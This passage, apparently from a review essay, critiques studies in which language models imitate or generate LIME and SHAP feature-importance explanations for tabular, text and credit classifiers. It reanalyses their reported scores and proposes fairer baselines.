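| Adult | 0.907 / 0.743 | 0.909 / 0.632 | 0.999 / 0.997 | 0.938 / 0.801 |

The result for imitating LIME on Blood is doubtful. Its scores were 0.708 and 0.465 in the 2023 version of the paper and changed in the revision, while the other Blood scores stayed the same. The revised row also gives a PGU of 0.000 for the imitation and 0.008 for LIME, but two explainers that rank the features almost identically should have almost the same PGU.

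### One ranking for every input

GPT-4 may be able to imitate LIME or the gradient without learning how either works. A logistic regression has the same reference ranking for every record, and the gradient always reproduces that ranking because it multiplies every coefficient $w_i$ by the same factor, $f(x)(1-f(x))$. All four examples in the prompt therefore contain the same ranking, which is also the correct answer for the fifth record, so GPT-4 can ignore the records and copy the letters. LIME's rankings vary a little on Credit and Adult, but that variation comes from random sampling and contains no pattern to learn.

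The standard errors suggest that GPT-4 came close to copying, giving almost everyone the same list of features. When it imitated Integrated Gradients on Adult, its RA was 0.804 with a reported standard error of 0.000, meaning less than 0.0005. Swapping the sixth and seventh features in a list of 13 changes RA by about 0.13, so the standard error would have been larger if even a few percent of the answers had differed from the rest by such a swap.

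The sample size behind that conclusion is uncertain. Kroeger and colleagues describe these figures as averages over 100 test inputs, but on the Adult network the standard error of PGI is 0.004 for the imitations and 0.014 for the gradient, which would make sense if the imitations covered about 1,000 inputs. The estimate of "a few percent" assumes about 1,000 inputs. With 100, the answers would have to be even more uniform.

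The repeated list didn't exactly match the ranking from Integrated Gradients, since an exact copy would have an RA of 1.000. GPT-4 may have made the same mistake each time it wrote out the 13 letters, or the script that reads the replies may have dropped part of them, but neither would be evidence of learning.

GPT-3.5's performance also fits the copying explanation. Kroeger and colleagues (2023) reported that it was on par with GPT-4 with this prompt, although GPT-4 did better on the Adult dataset according to the caption of the relevant chart. In the comparison across all four prompts, GPT-3.5 had been clearly worse at ranking features. A task on which the two models perform similarly probably doesn't require much analysis.

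Copying doesn't explain one result. In a separate table, GPT-4 with the explanation prompt identified the top feature correctly for only 49% of the Recidivism inputs. These can't be the same answers that produced the RA of 0.958 above. Putting the wrong feature first lowers the RA of a six-feature ranking by at least 0.39, so an average of 0.958 requires the right top feature for at least 89% of inputs. The two tables presumably come from different runs, and it is unclear which one to believe.

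### Nobody compared imitated SHAP with SHAP

SHAP would be a better test of imitation, because its rankings differ from person to person even for a logistic regression. GPT-4's imitation of SHAP looks very close on Recidivism, with an FA of 0.666 and an RA of 0.216, against 0.670 and 0.200 for SHAP itself.

But all four numbers measure agreement with the coefficients. Suppose the coefficients rank four features A, B, C, D. For one defendant, SHAP returns B, A, C, D and GPT-4 returns A, B, D, C. Both rankings have two features in the right position, so both have an RA of 0.5 at $k=4$, but they don't place any feature in the same position as each other.

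SHAP's low scores are also a problem, because guessing can easily match an explainer that agrees with the reference about as often as chance. A random order of $d$ features has an expected RA of $1/d$. Its expected FA at each $k$ is $k/d$, which averages to $(d+1)/2d$ when $k$ runs from 1 to $d$, as it does in this experiment. These formulas give the first column below.

| Logistic regression | Random order | SHAP | GPT-4 imitating SHAP |
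|---|---|---|---|
| Blood | 0.625 / 0.250 | 0.773 / 0.516 | 0.684 / 0.401 |
| Recidivism | 0.583 / 0.167 | 0.670 / 0.200 | 0.666 / 0.216 |
| Credit | 0.550 / 0.100 | 0.525 / 0.086 | 0.543 / 0.067 |
| Adult | 0.538 / 0.077 | 0.662 / 0.107 | 0.676 / 0.069 |

On Credit, both SHAP and its imitation do slightly worse than a random order. On Recidivism, SHAP's RA has a standard error of 0.024 and is within 0.033 of what a random order would get. On Blood, where SHAP is well above chance, the imitation scores clearly lower than SHAP.

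The formula for FA also explains why these scores are much higher than those in the main experiment. At $k=d$, both lists contain every feature, so FA is 1 whatever the order. SHAP's FA on Credit is 0.525 here, but it was 0.212 when Kroeger and colleagues averaged over the top one to three features. The FA of 0.909 for imitated LIME on Adult therefore can't be compared with the 0.669 that the PG-ICL prompt achieved on the same black box.

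In some cases the imitation agreed with the coefficients more closely than the original explainer did. In 2023, Kroeger and colleagues took this as a hint that language models use their internal knowledge to improve on weak explainers. But the prompt contains only letters and numbers, so it is unclear what knowledge would help. A higher score also shows that the imitation was inexact, since a perfect imitation of SHAP would get the same score as SHAP.

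Repeating a typical ranking can produce the same effect. Suppose a lender's model uses only debt and recent inquiries, debt has the larger coefficient, and SHAP ranks debt first for 70 of 100 borrowers. A language model that always answers "debt, inquiries" matches the coefficients for all 100 borrowers, while SHAP matches them for 70. The language model would appear to have improved on SHAP, although it failed to reproduce SHAP's ranking for the other 30.

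### Neural networks, and copies that are good enough

The copying objection applies less to the results for neural networks, because a network's gradient can rank features differently for different inputs. The imitations score well here too. Averaged over all $k$, the PGI on the Adult network is 0.230 for imitated LIME and 0.235 for LIME, and on Recidivism it is 0.165 and 0.164. The exception is Blood, where imitated LIME gets 0.099 and LIME gets 0.121. Kroeger and colleagues also report that imitated LIME matched LIME and the gradient methods on a larger network with six hidden layers, but they give those results only as a chart.

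Scores for the top feature alone are more informative because they exclude values of $k$ at which nearly every feature counts as important. On the Adult network, the explanation prompt has a PGI of 0.224, identical to the gradient's, while P-ICL has 0.160 and PG-ICL 0.179. On the other three networks, the explanation prompt's PGI is within 0.003 of the gradient's. GPT-4 achieved these scores without any information about how the network behaves near the input.

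GPT-4 may have learned from four examples how the network's most important feature changes with the input. A simpler explanation is that the same feature is most important for nearly everyone. One feature dominates the Adult network, and four scattered examples would be enough to reveal it. To decide between these explanations, we would need to know how often the gradient's ranking changes across the 100 test inputs, which Kroeger and colleagues don't report.

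Copying LIME's rankings is reasonable if the copies are correct and the goal is to explain thousands of inputs with little computation. But if the rankings barely vary, running LIME once and reusing its answer takes the least computation and needs no language model. The explanation prompt is useful only when rankings vary too much for one answer to be adequate, but regularly enough for a few examples to reveal the pattern. An example might be a black box whose feature rankings differ between homeowners and renters.

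### A fairer test

Testing for imitation requires three changes. The test should compare the language model's explanation with the imitated explainer's own output for the same input, use an explainer whose rankings vary across inputs, and include a baseline that always gives the most common ranking among the examples.

For the 100 borrowers, the baseline identifies SHAP's top feature correctly 70% of the time, so a language model that scores 75% has gained only 5 of the 30 available points. Another useful baseline would find the example most similar to the new record and copy its ranking. If GPT-4 can't beat that, it has at best learned to look up the nearest case.

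Kroeger and colleagues could run part of this test without new prompts, because they already have SHAP's rankings for the test inputs and GPT-4's imitations to compare with them. Geng and colleagues do use the explainer being imitated as the reference in their work on credit.

Including SHAP's scores in the prompt, instead of only its rankings, could also help the language model. For a linear model, a feature's SHAP values lie on a straight line, so two borrowers with different debts are enough to determine it. If a debt of 0.55 has a SHAP value of 0.02 and a debt of 0.75 has one of 0.10, the slope is $0.08/0.20=0.40$ and the line crosses zero at 0.50, so we can calculate the SHAP value of any other debt. The ranking "inquiries, debt" shows only that one number is larger than another. Real black boxes are seldom this simple, but rankings discard information that would help with any of them.

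### Transformers trained on tables

Research on tabular foundation models, which are transformers trained on tables instead of text, comes closer to the fair test. The best known, TabPFN, was trained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets, according to *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026). Like GPT-4, it learns in context, but it learns from a table of solved cases and predicts the missing value in a new row.

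Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *ExplainerPFN*, gave TabPFN between two and ten records with the black box's predictions and SHAP values, and had it estimate the SHAP values of new records. They used 11 public datasets and compared the estimates with the actual SHAP values. They did the same with two conventional models, a random forest and a small neural network, each trained on the same examples. The next table gives the median correlation across the 11 datasets when the black box was itself a random forest of 500 trees.

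| Explainer | 2 examples | 4 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Random forest | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Small neural network | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

With four examples, the number Kroeger and colleagues used in their prompts, TabPFN's correlation ranged from 0.04 on the Abalone dataset to 0.845 on its best dataset. Four examples can therefore be enough, but often aren't. Fonseca and Stoyanovich claim in their abstract that two examples give high fidelity to SHAP, but their results contradict this. With two examples, TabPFN's best correlation was 0.19 and the best for any method was 0.413.

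Giving everyone the same scores should produce a correlation near zero on this test, because for a linear model each feature's SHAP values average zero across the data. Another trivial method does better. The explainers receive the prediction, so they could subtract the average prediction from it and divide the difference, which the SHAP values must sum to, equally among the $m$ features. If the features' SHAP values average zero and are uncorrelated with one another, this method's correlation over all people and features is $1/\sqrt{m}$. That is 0.50 for four features and 0.33 for nine, so a median of 0.41 may be less impressive than it appears. Fonseca and Stoyanovich do not include this baseline.

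Their main proposal, ExplainerPFN, uses no example explanations. To train it, they generated synthetic datasets from random causal graphs, fitted a small neural network to each, and calculated the network's SHAP values. The transformer learned to predict those values from the inputs and the network's predictions. On the 11 real datasets, again with a random forest as the black box, its median correlation was 0.44. Correlations ranged from 0.098 to 0.897, with the highest on a dataset of banknotes.

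ExplainerPFN can't query the black box, and predictions alone don't determine the explanation. Suppose income and education always rise together in a lender's records. A model that uses only income and one that uses only education could make identical predictions for every borrower, yet SHAP would credit different features. Fonseca and Stoyanovich acknowledge this, describing their explanations as "true to the data" rather than "true to the model", and recommend using them for triage when the model is inaccessible. Like a language model that guesses from feature names, ExplainerPFN relies on prior expectations, but it learned them from synthetic tables instead of text. *FADO* (2026) explicitly makes the same choice. Its transformer estimates the effect of intervening on each feature in the world, rather than explaining a particular fitted model.

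Fonseca and Stoyanovich tested no language models, so their experiments don't show whether GPT-4 would do better or worse than TabPFN. TabPFN has the advantage of having been trained on numerical tables, and it received SHAP scores, whereas GPT-4 received only letters in order. It seems unlikely that GPT-4 could learn SHAP reliably from four rankings when TabPFN often fails with four sets of scores.

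*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* uses a transformer, TabPFN, for part of the calculation instead of having it imitate explanations. TabPFN estimates $v(S)$, the expected output when only some features are known, and the Shapley formula turns these estimates into attributions. Errors in the estimates still distort the attributions, but the method doesn't depend on how closely a new record resembles a handful of explained ones.

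Sena and Azevedo (2026), in *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models*, built the attributions into the predictor. Their model, ShapPFN, makes each prediction by adding up a baseline and one contribution per feature, and its training penalises contributions that don't behave like SHAP values. On 14 datasets with few features, the contributions had an average rank correlation of 0.954 with Kernel SHAP's results, compared with 0.687 when the model was trained without the penalty. ShapPFN took 0.06 seconds on average to calculate them, while Kernel SHAP took 610 seconds. ShapPFN explains only its own predictions, so a lender that already uses XGBoost would have to replace it with ShapPFN or train ShapPFN to reproduce XGBoost's outputs. With the second option, the explanations would describe how ShapPFN reproduces those outputs, which may differ from how XGBoost produces them.

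## Finding the important words for a text classifier

In the experiments on tables, letters replaced the feature names. In a text classifier, the features are the words themselves, and any language model associates "wonderful" with praise. When Kroeger and colleagues extended their prompts to text in 2024, they left the words visible. The language model could therefore have reached a correct answer from the classifier's recorded behaviour or from what it had learned about English.

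### Deleting words instead of adding noise

The black boxes were three small sentiment classifiers, each a single-layer transformer. They labeled sentences from Yelp, IMDb and Amazon reviews as positive or negative, and were right 71%, 76% and 73% of the time.

Kroeger and colleagues perturb a sentence by deleting a random subset of its words, as LIME does, and then run the classifier on the remaining words. The prompt contains the original sentence and 16 deletions, each with the resulting change in the predicted class. The language model then names the three most important words in order.

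The faithfulness measures also use deletion. If $T$ is the set of the $k$ words that an explanation ranks highest, then

$$\mathrm{PGI}_{\text{text}}=|f(x)-f(x\text{ without }T)|,\qquad \mathrm{PGU}_{\text{text}}=|f(x)-f(\text{only }T)|.$$

Deleting a given set of words always gives the same result, so there is no noise to average over. As before, the scores combine the results for $k=1$ to $3$. PGU is harder to interpret for text than for tables. At $k=1$ it deletes all but one word, so it depends on how the classifier handles one-word inputs, which probably differ a lot from its training data.

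Like the comparison on tables, this one omits the baseline of changing one feature at a time. For text, that baseline deletes each word in turn, which is guaranteed to find the answer with the highest PGI at $k=1$. A sentence of six words and a full stop needs eight queries, including one for the original. With 64 queries, one could find the best set of one, two or three items.

### Scores on three sets of reviews

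Each cell shows PGI-text (higher is better) followed by PGU-text (lower is better), averaged over 100 test sentences. For each dataset, the last row shows whichever of six gradient-based methods had the highest PGI.

| Explainer | Yelp | IMDb | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.382 / 0.239 | 0.486 / 0.163 | 0.429 / 0.181 |
| LIME-16 | 0.380 / 0.258 | 0.359 / 0.201 | 0.396 / 0.171 |
| GPT-4, perturbation prompt | 0.300 / 0.293 | 0.332 / 0.205 | 0.409 / 0.222 |
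| GPT-4, PG-ICL | 0.349 / 0.243 | 0.318 / 0.251 | 0.386 / 0.238 |
| Random | 0.271 / 0.251 | 0.291 / 0.284 | 0.304 / 0.281 |
| Best gradient method | 0.301 / 0.305 | 0.229 / 0.373 | 0.327 / 0.272 |

Kroeger and colleagues conclude that their prompts beat the gradient methods and approach LIME. On Amazon, GPT-4 with the perturbation prompt has a PGI 0.013 higher than LIME-16's, but each score has a standard error of about 0.04, so the difference is too small to show which is better. LIME-16 has the lower PGU.

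How close GPT-4 comes to LIME depends on the dataset. On a scale where random choice scores 0% and LIME 100%, the perturbation prompt's PGI scores 84% for Amazon, 26% for Yelp and 21% for IMDb. GPT-4's PGI lead over random choice on IMDb is only about one standard error. Its PGU on IMDb is better evidence that it found some important words, since 0.205 is well below the value for random choice and almost equal to that for LIME-16.

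The comparison with LIME-16 may be fairer here than it was for tables. Kroeger and colleagues describe the deletions as random, so GPT-4 probably didn't benefit from rows selected from a large pool. LIME-16 still has the advantage of receiving probabilities.

The extra guidance in PG-ICL raised PGI on Yelp and lowered it on the other two datasets. The newer GPT-4-0125-preview had done better than GPT-4 on tabular data, but on text its PGI was higher in only one of six comparisons. With PG-ICL on Yelp, its PGI was 0.244, below that of random choice.

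### Gradient methods that do worse than chance

Beating the gradient methods means little here, because 13 of their 18 scores across the three datasets are below those of random choice. On IMDb, all six methods have a lower PGI than random choice, and the worst scores 0.140, less than half the random score. An explainer that had learned nothing about the classifier should score about the same as random choice, so results this low suggest a mistake in how the methods were applied.

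A text classifier's output has no gradient with respect to a word, because a word can't change by a small amount. Kroeger and colleagues instead score each number in the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the classifier, and add these scores to get one score per word. Positive and negative scores can cancel in that sum. The sign of the total may also matter. If the words were ranked by signed score instead of by absolute value, a word that pushed strongly against the prediction would come last, although deleting it would change the probability a lot.

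One of the six, Layer Activation, returns the values in the embedding layer without relating them to the classifier's output, so it doesn't measure importance. On tabular data, gradients had been close to the best possible answer, so GPT-4's lead over them on text probably reflects this setup more than GPT-4's ability.

### "It looked like a wonderful story."

Kroeger and colleagues print one complete GPT-4 reply for a text classifier. For the sentence "It looked like a wonderful story.", GPT-4 lists "it", "looked" and "like" as the most important words, in that order. The reason given in the reply is that removing a word on its own shows whether the word matters, and that "it" was removed twice and the output changed both times.

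The prompt contradicts this. It lists the removal of "it" alone twice, with a change of 0 each time. Removing "looked" alone did change the class, so GPT-4 was right about that word. No row removes "like" alone.

The next table counts how often the class changed in nine of the printed rows, depending on whether each word was removed or kept.

| Word | Changes when removed | Changes when kept |
|---|---|---|
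| a | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 |
| wonderful | 3 of 3 | 2 of 6 |
| like | 1 of 1 | 4 of 8 |
| looked | 3 of 4 | 2 of 5 |
| story | 3 of 5 | 2 of 4 |
| it | 3 of 5 | 2 of 4 |

Nine rows are too few to establish that "a" mattered to the classifier, especially as several remove four or more words at once. But nothing in them supports putting "it" first, and GPT-4 seems to have misread the list. Its answer is the first three words of the sentence in their original order, which resembles its tendency to list nearly tied features alphabetically. Four of the printed rows begin with "it looked like", which may have made those words stand out.

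This reply at least shows that GPT-4 wasn't relying on its knowledge of sentiment, because if it had ignored the rows and guessed, it would surely have answered "wonderful".

### Knowing sentiment without consulting the classifier

In other replies, the same knowledge could make a language model look more faithful than it is. Suppose a classifier correctly labels "The food was awful" as negative. "Awful" is probably the most important word, and a language model could pick it without using any of the deletions. It would get a high PGI for an answer that contains no information about this classifier. Such guesses will score better the more a classifier behaves like a competent reader.

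Training a classifier on reversed labels, so that it calls praise negative and complaints positive, can test only whether a language model correctly reports the direction in which a word pushes the prediction. It doesn't work as a control for a ranking of words, because the reversed classifier would still depend on "awful" and "wonderful", only with the opposite sign, and the measures ignore sign. A ranking guessed from sentiment would score as well as it did with the original labels.

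Arbitrary labels would be a better test. For example, one could label reviews by whether they contain the word "Tuesday" and train a classifier on those labels. A faithful explanation would name "Tuesday", but an explainer that relied on knowledge of sentiment would give the wrong answer. Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup classifier, which relied on "Posting", is a naturally occurring example.

Three easier controls need no new classifier. Replacing each word with a code, as in the tabular prompts, would remove its meaning. Giving the language model only the sentence and the predicted class would show how well it can guess the important words, and any improvement from adding the deletions would be due to the classifier's behaviour. Kroeger and colleagues could also score the existing replies separately for the 24% to 29% of sentences that their classifiers got wrong, where sentiment is most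 likely to mislead. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published any of these controls for a language model that explains a text classifier.

The nearest evidence comes from *Explaining Explanations using Large Language Models* (Lungu and Trăușan-Matu, 2025), which had ChatGPT, Claude and LLaMA restate existing LIME or SHAP scores for an IMDb sentiment classifier in plain prose. The classifier had got half of the examined reviews wrong. For some of the misclassified reviews, Claude built its explanation around the words that supported the correct sentiment instead of the classifier's prediction.

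Claude may have inferred the wrong prediction because the first prompt didn't state it. When the researchers told it what the classifier had predicted, Claude corrected that statement but left its account of the most relevant words unchanged. They saw no such problem with ChatGPT or LLaMA. They manually read explanations for only a handful of reviews, so their evidence shows that the error can happen but not how often. The error is still worrying because Claude had the correct scores in its prompt.

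### Letting the language model write the perturbations

Some researchers instead use the language model only to write altered versions of the text. The black box classifies these versions, and a linear model fitted to the results assigns the word weights, as in LIME.

The motivation is that deleting words often leaves ungrammatical text. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "The movie was bad" becoming "movie bad". A classifier trained on ordinary sentences may give unpredictable outputs for such fragments, and LIME would then fit its weights to those outputs.

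*LLiMe* (Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to generate whole neighbouring sentences, which may contain words that the original did not. The classifier's predictions guide the generation so that the neighbours include examples of every class, whereas simply deleting words may leave every copy in the same class. *Large Language Models-Based Local Explanations of Text Classifiers* (2025) presents an earlier version of the method and reports better results than well-known competitors on measures that include comprehensiveness and sufficiency. These two measures, which resemble PGI-text and PGU-text, test how the prediction changes when one removes the important words or keeps only those.

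A free paraphrase can change vocabulary, tone and word order together, which makes it hard to tell which change moved the prediction. Mihaila and colleagues therefore restrict what the language model may alter. Their method, LIME-LLM, works as follows:

1. Choose a mask, which is a set of words to replace. All other words must stay exactly as they are.
2. Have the language model fill the gaps to make one fluent sentence. For half of the 20 variants it tries to preserve the predicted class ("neutral infill"), and for the other half it tries to flip it ("boundary infill").
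3. Run the black box on all 20 variants.
4. Fit LIME's weighted linear model to the results, measuring each variant's closeness to the original by both wording and meaning.

This can correct a language model's assumptions. Suppose a black box classifies "The plot was dull" as negative because of an accidental pattern in its training data involving "plot", and the word "dull" has no effect on the prediction.

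| Variant | Words replaced | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| The plot was boring | dull | negative |
| The plot was brilliant | dull | negative |
| The acting was dull | plot | positive |
| The acting was superb | plot, dull | positive |

The linear model gives all the weight to "plot" because its weights depend on the black box's answers, although the language model that wrote the variants would probably have named "dull" as the most important word.

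The language model's knowledge can still influence the explanation through the choice of masks. Mihaila and colleagues favour masking words likely to matter, such as strong sentiment words, so that the language model's replacements can flip the class. If "plot" were never replaced, or were replaced only together with "dull", the linear model could not single out "plot" as responsible.

The mix of neutral and boundary variants also affects how important a word looks. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives "The plot was dull" a 0.9 probability of being negative. Replacing "dull" with "boring" (a neutral variant) might leave that at 0.9, while replacing it with "brilliant" (a boundary variant) might lower it to 0.1. The linear model's input records only that "dull" is gone in both cases, so the model fits the average drop of 0.4. The drop would be zero with only neutral variants and 0.8 with only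 boundary variants. A word replaced mostly in boundary variants will therefore look more important than one replaced mostly in neutral variants, even if the classifier is equally sensitive to both.

Using a language model also adds a second black box to the explanation. *Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation by Probability-based Editing* (Cai, Zimek and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by editing the text with a probability-based procedure instead of a neural text generator.

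### Human highlights as the answer key

Mihaila and colleagues tested LIME-LLM with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the writer. The black boxes were versions of BERT, a widely used language-understanding model, trained for three tasks: sentiment (the SST-2 dataset), hate speech (HateXplain) and grammatical acceptability (CoLA). The researchers explained the black boxes' predictions for 50 texts from each dataset.

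The reference was a set of words that people had marked as the reason for the correct label. ROC-AUC is the probability that an explainer gives a marked word a higher score than an unmarked one, so random scoring would give 0.5.

| Explainer | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
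| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM has the highest score on every dataset, and Mihaila and colleagues emphasise that it beats LIME by 34% to 135%. That range is misleading because LIME scores far below chance on two of the datasets. Random scores would beat LIME by 96% on CoLA.

LIME's scores look as if its rankings were inverted. Its standard software explains class 1 unless the user chooses another, and Mihaila and colleagues report using the official implementation with default parameters. In the usual coding, class 1 means "acceptable" in CoLA and "normal" in HateXplain, but they tested only unacceptable sentences and hateful or offensive posts. If LIME explained class 1 for these texts, the words that counted most against that class would come last. SST-2 had equal numbers of positive and negative sentences, so half the rankings would be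 inverted and the average score would be near 0.5, as it is.

This is a conjecture, but it would explain all three scores. Reversing the rankings would give LIME about 0.75 on CoLA and 0.66 on HateXplain, both higher than LIME-LLM's scores.

LLiMe also scores below chance on all three datasets, which is hard to reconcile with its developers' favourable results. On HateXplain, it failed to produce a valid explanation for 86% of the texts, probably because the language model refused to paraphrase toxic content.

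LIME-LLM's lead over Integrated Gradients is more informative, but it is small on SST-2 and depends on the language model. When GPT-4.1 wrote the variants, LIME-LLM scored 0.578 on SST-2 and 0.550 on HateXplain, below Integrated Gradients on both. Integrated Gradients also had a larger area under the precision-recall curve on those two datasets, even when Claude wrote the variants.

A deeper problem is that agreement with marked words measures plausibility. The marked words show why a person would call a sentence negative, but BERT may have labeled it negative on some other basis. Mihaila and colleagues also explained only texts that the classifier labeled correctly, which excludes many cases where the basis for its label would differ from a person's reasons. On this test, the LIME result showing that a classifier relied on "Posting" would count as an error.

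A language model can find many of the important words without the classifier. To create practice data, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet mark the important words from the text alone. On small sets of examples marked by people, it found 77% of the marked words for SST-2 and 92% for CoLA, and most of the words it chose were correct. LIME-LLM's masks favour words that seem important, so its score could also reflect, at least in part, what a language model can find without the classifier.

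It is also unclear how the reference labels were made. According to the main text, two people labeled the SST-2 and CoLA test sets independently, but according to the appendix, they verified marks that a language model had made. If the appendix is right, the test partly measures agreement between two versions of Claude.

LIME-LLM does have the practical advantage of needing only 20 black-box queries and one language model call per text. This took about 23 seconds with Claude, while LLiMe made about 24 calls per text and took more than four minutes. Testing whether the 20 variants also give more faithful explanations would require scoring the explanations against the classifier's behaviour. Deletion-based scores such as PGI-text would not be enough on their own, because they favour LIME, which uses the same kind of broken text.

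### Counterfactuals as an aid to ranking

A boundary variant that changes the class is a counterfactual, a minimally edited text that gets a different prediction. In an example from Nguyen (2025), a language model changes "It is a bad movie" to "It is a great movie" to get a positive label from a separate classifier. The edit suggests that "bad" was responsible for the original prediction.

Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, tested whether writing such an edit first helps a language model rank words. In their experiments the language model explains its own classifications, but the procedure would also work with an external classifier checking the edits. They compared three versions:

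- In direct prompting, the language model classifies a review and lists the most important words in one reply.
- In the parallel version, it classifies the review, writes a counterfactual and classifies that too. If the class has changed, it sees both texts and lists the important words.
- In the sequential version, it lists the words directly, then writes and checks a counterfactual, and may revise its list.

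To score a list, they masked the chosen words and had the language model fill the gaps so as to reverse the sentiment. The decision-changing rate is the share of reviews for which the new text changed its classification. These are the rates for three words, with 100 reviews per dataset:

| Procedure | Amazon, Llama 3 70B | SST-2, Llama 3 70B | IMDb, Llama 3 70B | Amazon, GPT-4o | SST-2, GPT-4o | IMDb, GPT-4o |
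|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| Parallel | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| Sequential | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.46 |

Across all list lengths, the parallel version did better than direct prompting in 11 of 16 comparisons and tied in the other five. But its average advantage was only about 0.02, and a rate based on 100 reviews has a standard error of up to 0.05. The comparisons also reuse the same reviews, so they are not independent. The sequential version did about 0.01 better than direct prompting on average, but worse in several of the Amazon comparisons.

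Even that small advantage may not come from the counterfactuals. In Tan and colleagues' printed prompts for Amazon, the parallel version tells the language model to exclude stop words, such as "the" and "it", but the direct version doesn't. Excluding them could raise the rate by itself, since a stop word wastes one of the list's three places.

A list of words can also score well on the decision-changing rate even if those words had no effect on the original classification. For example, if the list for "The case arrived on Monday and fits well" contains "arrived" and "Monday", the language model can replace them to write "The case broke on arrival and fits well", which might well be classified as negative. Three masked words make up more than a quarter of the average Amazon review in the sample, which leaves plenty of room to reverse the sentiment whichever words are masked. Tan and colleagues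 didn't score randomly chosen words as a baseline, so a rate of 0.93 could reflect good explanations or just the freedom to rewrite that much of the text.

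## Credit and health models with named features

In the text experiments, the language model received real words and the classifier's responses to edited sentences. Geng and colleagues' credit study gave the language model real feature names but no evidence of how the predicted risk would change if a borrower's values changed.

The researchers trained two black boxes, a logistic regression and an XGBoost model, on 70% of 39,239 LendingClub loans, about one in seven of which had defaulted. From the remaining loans they drew 500 borrowers, split equally among correct and incorrect predictions of default and of repayment. For every borrower and black box, GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each copied a ranking they were given in one task and produced the ranking themselves in another.

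### Copying a finished ranking

The language models made one mistake in copying 3,000 lists of 24 names each, or about 72,000 names. Claude changed "2 Years" to "2 Months" in "Number of Delinquencies in Past 2 Years".

This is a good result on a very easy task. The printed prompt contains only the ordered list of names and an instruction to reproduce it, so the language models had no borrower data that might have led them to rearrange it. A short script could copy the list without errors. A lender would want a language model to do more, such as write a letter that discusses the borrower's values, and the model would then have more chances to depart from the ranking.

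Geng and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't try shuffled rankings or decoy features, and they suggest doing so with prompts that contain both the ranking and the borrower's values. For example, a prompt could rank delinquencies first for a borrower who has none. A language model that follows the ranking would keep them first, while one that relies on its knowledge of credit might move them down.

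*ContextualSHAP* (2025) describes a software library that gives a language model more freedom in writing up SHAP values, in this case for a liver disease classifier. The language model wrote that cholesterol, one of the features, is known for its link to heart disease, but that its role in the classifier suggests some correlation with liver health. The SHAP value shows only that the classifier used cholesterol. This comment gives the reader a reason to accept that use, but the language model could have written something similar if the classifier had picked up a coincidence in the data.

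### Guessing the top four features

In the second task, the language models received a borrower's feature values and the predicted risk, and named the four features that most likely contributed to the prediction. Some prompts also included two other borrowers and their correct top four features. The scores are feature agreement (FA) at $k=4$. The reference is SHAP for XGBoost and a calculation from the coefficients for the logistic regression.

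| Language model | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples | XGBoost, no examples | XGBoost, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.199 | 0.515 | 0.214 | 0.383 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.064 | 0.415 | 0.233 | 0.321 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.067 | 0.182 | 0.102 | 0.204 |
| Four random features | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

Without examples, even the best score amounts to 0.93 correct features out of four, compared with 0.67 for random choice. None of the 2,994 usable replies contained all four correct features, and only ten contained three. Random choice would have produced about 23 replies with three.

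The scores well below chance are more puzzling. Claude named none of the logistic regression's top four features for 381 of the 500 borrowers, whereas random lists would miss all four for about 228. Ignorance of credit would not explain this gap, so Claude probably has a stable view of what matters in lending that conflicts with the reference.

Yet Claude scored 0.233 on XGBoost with a prompt that differed only in the name of the black box and the borrower's details. Geng and colleagues suggest that XGBoost's SHAP rankings may be closer to general ideas about credit because it predicts better (its area under the precision-recall curve is 0.38, against 0.27 for the logistic regression). The way they calculated the two references could also explain the difference.

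Gemini may have scored low simply because it listed too few features. When asked to rank all 24 features, it gave no complete ranking in 1,997 valid replies, and many replies contained only one or two features. If some of its four-feature lists were also too short, it had fewer chances to score. Geng and colleagues report excluding a few truncated replies from the four-feature task, but not how many features the remaining replies contained.

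GPT-4-turbo and Claude did return complete rankings. For the top five features, where chance is 0.208, their FA was as follows.

| Language model | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples | XGBoost, no examples | XGBoost, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.392 | 0.609 | 0.228 | 0.423 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.210 | 0.536 | 0.242 | 0.315 |

The researchers compared the order of the features using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair of features the same way and −1 when they order every pair the opposite way. They calculated it only for features that appear in both lists. With two examples, $\tau$ for the top 20 features was between 0.36 and 0.40 for the logistic regression and between 0.12 and 0.15 for XGBoost. The values for the top five mean little, because two lists that share only one feature have no pair to compare.

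These results don't show that perturbation prompts fail. Geng and colleagues measured how well a language model's assumptions about credit match two particular models, and how much two examples help. GPT-4 did much better with Kroeger and colleagues' perturbation prompts, but those experiments used different data and references, and the prompts showed how the black box behaved.

### Contributions measured from zero

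For the logistic regression, Geng and colleagues rank the features by $\beta_jx_j$, where $\beta_j$ is the coefficient of feature $j$ and $x_j$ is the borrower's value. These products and the intercept add up to the log-odds of default, so the decomposition is exact. But it measures each contribution relative to a feature value of zero, which is a strange baseline for a credit score.

Suppose a model's log-odds fall by 0.01 for each point of credit score and rise by 0.20 for each recent inquiry. The average borrower has a score of 715 and one inquiry, and an applicant has a score of 700 and three inquiries.

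| | Credit score | Inquiries |
|---|---|---|
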